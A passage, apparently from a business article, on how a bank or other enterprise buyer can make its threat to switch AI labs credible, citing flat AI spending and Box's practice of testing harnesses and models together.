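The bank's threat to leave is also credible only if another lab offers better controls. Even if none does, the bank can give its next project to whichever lab accepts its terms. That is cheaper than moving a system that already works, and the current lab still loses some of the growth it expected. Big Technology reports that businesses' spending on AI usage didn't grow in August or September, so labs may have to compete harder for new projects than they did in the spring.

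A buyer can make its threat to leave more credible by preparing before it needs to. It can keep its instructions and test cases separate from any one lab's tools, and run those tests on a competitor's model every few months. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, says the harness affects results more than the choice among today's best models, and Box now tests harnesses and models together. A company that owns its harness can also keep its limits on the agent when it changes labs.
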